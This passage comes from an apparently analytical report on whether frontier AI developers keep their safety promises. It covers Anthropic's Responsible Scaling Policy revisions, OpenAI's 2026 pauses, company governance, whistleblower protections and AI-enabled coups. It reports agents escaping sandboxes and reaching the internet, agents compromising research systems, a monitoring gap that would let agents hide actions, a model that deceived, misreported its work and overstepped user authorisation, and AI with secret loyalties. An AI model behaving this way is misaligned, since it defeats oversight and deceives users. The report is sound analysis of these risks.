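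All these scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security might have good reasons to keep the details private, so a zero does not show that it broke a promise. A company that earned a point might have done the same thing without the promise. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

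The wording of the commitments made them easier to keep. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Phrases such as "advancing privacy" were open to many interpretations. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a progress report after, for example, six months. The scores are a fair guide to which companies explain what they are doing, but hardly any of the promises would have forced a company to give up a product or a lead over its rivals.

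### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic made a promise that could have cost it far more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Its models were then at ASL-2. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a higher level before the safeguards for that level were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

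Anthropic's promise to stop always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The clause was much broader in the second version, from October 2024. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. From that point, the promise depended on what Anthropic's rivals did, but this condition was in a footnote and many readers seem to have missed it.

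OpenAI added a similar condition to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), which relays a report by TechCrunch, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to admit the adjustment publicly, and to avoid any adjustment that meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose, but left this off its list of changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained about this change.

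Clauses like these mean that one company's failure can weaken every other company's promise. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent, and the others may then feel entitled to relax their safeguards too.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

Anthropic's policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included stronger security and automated filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy, because the work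 needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is not a neutral source, but his account is plausible, and if it is right, Anthropic kept a promise that was inconvenient to keep.

Anthropic did less well on another part of the policy. In 2023 it had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of ASL-4. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had published broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed warning tests. Critics accused it of quietly abandoning the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated because its October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It had published a marked-up copy of that revision, but its main summary of changes did not mention that it had dropped the promise.

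Anthropic could also argue that it had not definitely reached ASL-3, since it was applying the ASL-3 safeguards only as a precaution. But defining ASL-4 early was meant to set the requirements before Anthropic had a model that might fail them. Writing the definition would have required little money or computing power, and would mainly have limited Anthropic's later choices. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

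### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. These were the main changes:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would stop training and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable | Anthropic removed this language |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for two levels beyond current abilities | Requirements for the next level only |
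| Security against theft by states | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument", once a model could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In force | In force, whatever rivals do |
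| Rivals with better safeguards | No commitment | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable |
| Assessments of overall risk | Mainly system cards for individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
| Safety goals | No published roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not lower any existing ones. Under the old policy, it had promised strict future safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were lax. Now it promises weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It kept the official who oversees compliance, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures.

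The Risk Reports get outside scrutiny only in special cases. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing the danger from its model with the danger that already exists, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report. An independent reviewer must examine a report only if the model is extraordinarily capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the text.

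Anthropic also revised the list of dangers the policy covers, adding sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets and removing radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped its references to cyber operations, which it had previously kept under assessment without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within five months, both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

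### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main defence is that if it stopped to build better safeguards while other developers carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead. Williams and Freund agree that this collective action problem is real.

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered enormous costs or a pause. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then unless the company paused, possibly for years, or limited its business so severely that the effect would be similar. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

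His point about incentives applies well beyond this policy. If a company is reluctant to call a model dangerous because of what it would then have to do, outsiders should be wary of any promise that takes effect only when the company itself decides a model is dangerous. Anthropic responded by reducing what it must do after such a finding. That may lead to more honest reports, but it also lets Anthropic report that a model is dangerous and release it anyway.

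Some people who had followed Anthropic for years accused it of breaking a promise. They said its employees had privately described the policy as a firm commitment that outsiders should hold the company to, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They don't accept that removing the pause was an ordinary revision, because many of them saw the pause as the point of the policy. They also argue that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite a commitment as soon as it thinks keeping it would be a mistake.

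Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He says he hoped such policies would lead to regulation, that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for them, and that he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. But he wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause alone. Williams and Freund are more critical of the company, saying that many people took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

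Williams and Freund have a mixed view of the new version. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have been harmful. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much danger it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer what Anthropic did, which was to explain openly why it no longer meant to pause. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

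Critics still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They say other companies might copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, have been campaigning harder for it.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to act on it. Karnofsky did not think that the systems of early 2026 posed a high risk of catastrophe, and nobody has shown that the old policy would have required a pause at that time. But Anthropic withdrew the promise because it saw that keeping it would soon require a sacrifice, and a promise that lasts only until then would not have protected anyone. The public can more reasonably expect Anthropic to explain such a change than to avoid making one.

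### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has promised, more vaguely, to "respond appropriately" if going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and says this may include slowing or stopping development. It says it acted on this commitment when it paused in the summer of 2026.

The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that immediately after the incident the company also stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited form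 of code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could restart.

OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. By then OpenAI had another reason for caution, because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

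OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It did estimate that the new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored. That expense may be better evidence of commitment than the pause, because OpenAI will have to keep paying it after news coverage of the incident ends.

A smaller incident led to a broader pause in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It also found a gap in the network's filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not get onto the live internet.

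OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour.

OpenAI ended this pause in training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

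The 11-day figure is measured from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, by 27 September at the latest, so that pause lasted between four and eleven days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. If a rival had paused because OpenAI did and was relying on its public statements, it could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

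On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, during a trial review of some of its defences. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

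### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, during the wider pause, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

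OpenAI gave up a model with commercial advantages. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better than earlier models at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain explained that it is hard to make a model push through obstacles and also stay within its permissions, so the improvement and the fault may have been closely connected. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* adds that Anthropic launched a new model on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI still intended to train the underlying model further and use the results in later versions of GPT-6.

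Anthropic's postponement of its next model belongs with these cases, although it followed no single incident.

| Act of restraint | Length | Cost to the company | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks for models intended for release, longer for some other work | Delays to research, with no figures, and continuing costs for monitoring | The details come from OpenAI |
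| OpenAI's September pause | 4 to 11 days | Lost time and one abandoned training run | The dates come from OpenAI; METR and Redwood found weaknesses but did not verify the repairs |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version | An October launch in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product | Customers could see whether the model appeared, but the test results come from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least six weeks | A later start on its next model | Investors had a legally binding prospectus that mentioned a delay, but outsiders never saw the original date |

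### Good intentions or fear of the consequences?

OpenAI had strong selfish reasons for all three of its decisions. In July, agents had compromised its research systems, and almost any company would interrupt work after such a breach. GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused trouble for paying customers, who do not want an assistant that misreports its work or uses outside services without permission. OpenAI may therefore have expected to lose from going ahead (see the earlier table of gains and losses). If so, these decisions are weak evidence of whether it would refuse to take a risk when it alone stood to gain.

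OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general sued the company in June and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents the same week that OpenAI shelved the model. Releasing a model that OpenAI had found deceptive in its own tests would have given its opponents strong evidence against it.

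Still, fear may not explain everything OpenAI did. In September it stopped a lot of unrelated work, abandoned the training run and looked for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, when it could have closed the gap in its filters and restarted the same run. No court had ordered it to do any of this. A cautious lawyer might have recommended the same course, but so might an engineer worried about what the agents would do next.

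Pressure makes each decision weaker evidence of sincerity. In the example at the start of this section, an insincere company kept an expensive promise only 10 per cent of the time. If lawsuits and hearings would make it keep the promise half the time, a kept promise raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50 to about 58 per cent, rather than to 88. Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to a particular threat, but the company had something to gain from it, because it was seeking investors and recruits who valued its reputation for caution.

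If fear was a major reason AI companies behaved well in 2026, then the Florida lawsuit and the Senate hearing helped bring about that behavior. Weakening the law because companies had behaved well would remove one of their reasons for doing so.

The size of the sacrifice matters as much as the motive, and no frontier developer has yet stopped for long over a danger it did not know how to fix. OpenAI paused for days or weeks to repair faults that its engineers knew how to look for, and it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic's delay was also planned to last weeks. Karnofsky thought the old RSP might require a pause, which could have lasted years, but Anthropic gave up that promise before it had to choose whether to keep it.

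## What holds a company to its intentions when its owners, leaders and power change?

When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

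Amodei may mean this promise, but the public needs Anthropic to keep it for years, perhaps after he has left. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of passing permanently to leaders who do not share its founders' intentions. The chance that its leaders still share those intentions after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

Leaders who stay face new pressures as the company grows. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. These contracts give suppliers no control over the company, but Anthropic would still have to pay them during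 a long pause.

Amodei argues that the money from the listing strengthens Anthropic's resolve. He has a point, because Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and received roughly $79 billion more from it, so it can afford to delay a product. But its leaders have to be willing to order the delay, and they now have far more to gain from success. Amodei held about 245 million shares in September, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would still leave him about $4 billion. The pledge reduces his personal reason to want a higher share price, but he may also want the charities to receive more.

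OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to deal with this problem by giving control to people who are supposed to put the public before profit.

### How OpenAI's board lost a fight it had the right to win

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that outsiders could invest in, with a cap on their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. The directors chose their own successors, and investors could not appoint or remove directors. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, so it could dismiss the chief executive even if investors lost money.

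On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him off the board, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote, but it already supplied OpenAI's computing and offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Many of them held equity they had been about to sell in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

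The people involved still disagree about what Altman told the directors in private. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said he had withheld information and given the board an inaccurate picture of OpenAI's safety processes. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is more accurate.

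The crisis therefore shows little about Altman's intentions, but it shows how a board with full legal authority can lose control. The directors could dismiss Altman but could not stop the staff from rebuilding the company elsewhere. They also never gave employees a detailed explanation. A board that published clear evidence of a danger might keep more of the staff's support, though it would still be asking them to give up a lot of money.

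### OpenAI's present structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan under which its nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The present structure dates from October 2025.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's own directors still choose their successors. When the new structure took effect, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the company's shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only stockholders have the right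 to sue if the directors get the balance wrong, so the other people the company affects cannot.

The attorneys general obtained stronger terms on safety. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission. A committee of the Foundation, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a model's release. OpenAI also promised to notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance, so officials outside the company have some ability to object.

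However, when the structure took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman sits on both. If the company put profit before safety, the decision to remove its directors would fall mostly to those same directors. The arrangement gives investors less control than in an ordinary company, but it is a weak check on the people already in charge.

OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. It ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), but Brockman said in November that it would probably be ready for one in 2027, as UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* reports.

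### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit owns it. Instead, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes how control is divided:

1. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms.
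2. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors.
3. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
4. The board oversees the chief executive and other managers, who run the company.

Public investors in Anthropic get one vote per share, but they cannot outvote the founders or the Trust. Although the founders together own only about 13 per cent of the shares outstanding, each has one vote on how to use the special share, so four of them can decide most questions put to stockholders. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

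The Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it also cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to rely on the directors it elects. Its influence therefore depends on whom it appoints and whether it keeps its board seats filled. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, normally entitled to break a tie. In early October, therefore, he could have prevailed in an evenly split vote, even though the Trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board.

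Anthropic's founders would also lose their special share if too few of them stayed. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the share lapses after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' group for 90 days in a row. Until it lapses, the group's voting power does not shrink as founders leave, so if only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the votes.

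Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups, each serving three-year terms. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that companies once commonly used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers. The Trust would still elect the majority, so Anthropic would increasingly depend on trustees who have not been chosen yet.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
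| Who elects the company's directors? | The Foundation elects all of them | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes normally decide the others |
| Who chooses the people in control? | Foundation directors choose their successors | Trustees choose their successors; the founders hold their votes as founders |
| Who can remove directors? | The Foundation can remove any of them | The Trust can remove those it elects |
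| Who can overrule the controlling body? | No investor can, but the attorneys general can enforce the law on charities | The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, on thezvi's reading |
| Are its shares publicly traded? | No | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |

### Is the Trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the Trust came before the listing, from AI Lab Watch, a website that assessed developers' safety practices. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not published the thresholds. If a few large investors could meet them, the trustees might avoid upsetting those investors even if nobody ever used the power. AI Lab Watch accepted that some outside check on the trustees could be reasonable, since they too might behave badly. But it argued that the public could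 not assess the Trust without seeing its terms, and that Anthropic would have had little reason to hide them if they were strong.

Lawyers who worked on the Trust described it more favourably in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They called the supermajority a failsafe against the trustees' actions, and explained that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. They also said Anthropic saw the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

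Some Anthropic employees regard the Trust as meaningful oversight, with some reason. The trustees don't profit when the share price rises, and they choose most of the board. According to loops, Anthropic also had to notify the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give its directors a chance to intervene. Two of the directors the Trust apparently chose, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

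The listing documents answer part of AI Lab Watch's criticism. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, so they have less power over Anthropic than the size of their stakes suggests. But thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Anthropic gives non-founder employees a special class of shares for voting on a few matters, largely in proportion to the equity they have pledged to charity. This is some protection against the founders, who need the employees' support, but the founders lead the company that hires, pays and promotes those employees. The Trust looks better suited to resisting investors than founders.

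Expertise is another weakness. thezvi thinks the Trust is more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the directors it has chosen include a co-founder of Netflix. People with such backgrounds may be very good at spotting conflicts of interest but less able to judge claims about alignment.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how the Trust would behave in a serious conflict with management. A commenter on AI Lab Watch's post argued that people should assume most boards are mediocre until they see strong evidence otherwise. That seems fair after what happened at OpenAI, where the board's formal powers were much clearer than the Trust's were at the time.

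Critics also complain about private assurances. Several people who spoke with Amodei in Anthropic's early years, including investors, reportedly came away believing the company would not release models that advanced the frontier. Some employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment and may only have been a strategy at the time. Anthropic later released models that it publicly described as advancing the frontier. Whether it broke a promise depends on conversations that outsiders did not hear. Either way, the trustees cannot enforce an unwritten assurance.

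### When can employees stop a decision?

OpenAI's employees reversed the board's decision to fire their chief executive in 2023 because nearly all of them acted together, the company was worth little without them, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Workers at other frontier developers could use the same power to block a dangerous release, but OpenAI's employees used it to defeat the board that was supposed to restrain their chief executive.

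Employees who cannot get most of their colleagues to join them have much less power. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts. Leaving did not stop OpenAI, and their new company became another competitor. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning highly capable systems, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His warning reached a large audience, but people still at OpenAI kept control of the decisions he objected to.

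A company can give its staff authority to stop particular work, as OpenAI did for people who receive severe monitoring alerts. Otherwise, employees can stop a decision only if the company needs them, they find out early enough, and enough of them agree. An employee who learns about a danger after a release, or whose colleagues disagree, can only object, warn someone or leave. Leaving may make the next dangerous decision easier, because it removes someone who would have argued against it.

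Until 2024, OpenAI made it financially risky for former employees to warn anyone about the company. Saunders describes exit agreements under which they risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars, unless they promised not to criticise OpenAI. The agreements also barred them from revealing the promise. After journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the promise. Altman said he had not known about the provision, although Vox reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take the equity back.

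Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements and addressed them in July 2024 after a public complaint. One of its co-founders called the wording ambiguous, while critics cite former employees who say it was explicit.

Such agreements can suppress a warning even if some employees are brave. Suppose 20 people know about a danger, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of speaking out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the threat of losing money cuts each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance that anyone speaks out falls to about 33 per cent.

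In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevented criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal.

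California has since adopted part of this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who used it how they are responding.

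The protection is narrower than the letter requested. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across a danger might not qualify. It also does not give employees a general right to take confidential information to a journalist. An official who receives a report may be able to act on it, but the employee has no power to delay a release.

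Share ownership can weaken the check that employees provide. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading but had to keep most of the rest for up to 180 days. Employees still waiting to sell would lose money if they helped to cause a long pause, though those who have sold their shares can afford to resign.

### When a developer could seize power

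Boards, employees and courts can restrain a company only while it needs them or has to obey them. A developer with sufficiently capable AI might no longer need them or have to obey them. This danger could grow if researchers solved alignment, because a developer who wanted to seize power would then have AI systems that reliably helped.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examine how a small group could use AI to take control of a state. People who attempt a coup have always needed the help of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do this work, coup leaders would no longer have to persuade people to do it.

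Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make such a coup easier:

- *Loyalty to a leader.* A head of state or chief executive could replace people with AI systems that obey that leader rather than the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. If those systems helped to build later ones, they might pass the loyalty on, including to systems used by the military.
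- *Exclusive access.* A few people might control AI that was far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning strategy. Automated AI research could widen their lead.

The second is especially relevant to frontier developers, since they train the systems that governments and armies may buy. Only a few people might need to know about the plot, so an employee who would have reported it might never find out, particularly if AI systems did most of the technical work.

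The argument depends on abilities that no system has yet demonstrated, such as replacing most of the people who make an army or a government work. Governments would also have strong reasons to resist, and a developer that attempted a coup too early would probably fail. But waiting for proof that a coup could succeed before putting safeguards in place would be dangerous. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers and governments forbid the use of AI to assist coups, design systems to refuse such requests, and test them for secret loyalties. They also want strict controls on how insiders use the most capable systems, and they want several parties to have access to powerful capabilities.

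The public could learn little from a developer's past good conduct about how it would behave if it could seize power. An ambitious person who plans to do so has good reason to behave well beforehand, since investors, staff and regulators could still stop someone they distrusted. Suppose a trustworthy leader has a 99 per cent chance of passing each ordinary test of conduct, and a patient, ambitious one has a 95 per cent chance. If the public starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a leader who passes ten independent tests is still only about 60 per cent likely to be trustworthy, up from 50.

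A leader who seizes power need not have been a hypocrite. People who have never been able to take control of a country may not know what they would do if they could. A developer might sincerely believe that a rival was about to seize power and that it had to act first. Saunders observed the same reasoning in the race to build AGI, but much more would be at stake here. Much of the developer's earlier good behaviour may also have been due to employees and laws it could now ignore.

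Developers can provide better evidence by giving up power while they still need other people's cooperation. A chief executive who lets outsiders inspect how the company uses its most capable systems, or who makes sure that no small group can secretly instruct those systems, makes it harder for anyone to seize power later, even if the executive's intentions change or someone else takes over. Anthropic's founders divided their votes among seven people. But those votes and the Trust's rights over the board are legal powers, which restrain Anthropic only as long as courts can enforce them.

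## How has trust in experts' self-restraint worked in other industries?

Trusting experts to restrain themselves has gone badly in some industries and fairly well in others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone elsewhere. But molecular biologists and nuclear operators have a better record than chemical companies or Boeing, and the differences help to explain when the public can rely on self-restraint.

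### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease, for example by putting genes from a cancer-causing virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they could discuss the dangers. No law required anyone to comply, but no one is known to have broken the moratorium.

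About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which Berg and four co-authors published that June, allowed most recombinant DNA work to resume if scientists matched their precautions to the estimated risk. It described four levels of precaution. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out and used bacteria that could not spread outside the laboratory. Scientists would still put off cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of anything that might make a harmful product.

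At first outsiders could check very little of this. The statement asked scientists to follow its proposals until their governments had written codes of practice, and left each scientist to judge whether an experiment needed extra precautions. That changed in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued official guidelines modelled on Asilomar's. The NIH funded much of America's biomedical research, so it could withdraw funding from violators. It did so after Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

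No known outbreak has come from this research, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as the dangers came to look smaller. There may have been little harm for the moratorium to prevent, so it is better evidence that worried scientists will stop their work than that stopping averted a disaster.

### Chemical companies with a code and no penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls in the United States showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so every company's reputation suffered. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and more than a hundred recommended practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

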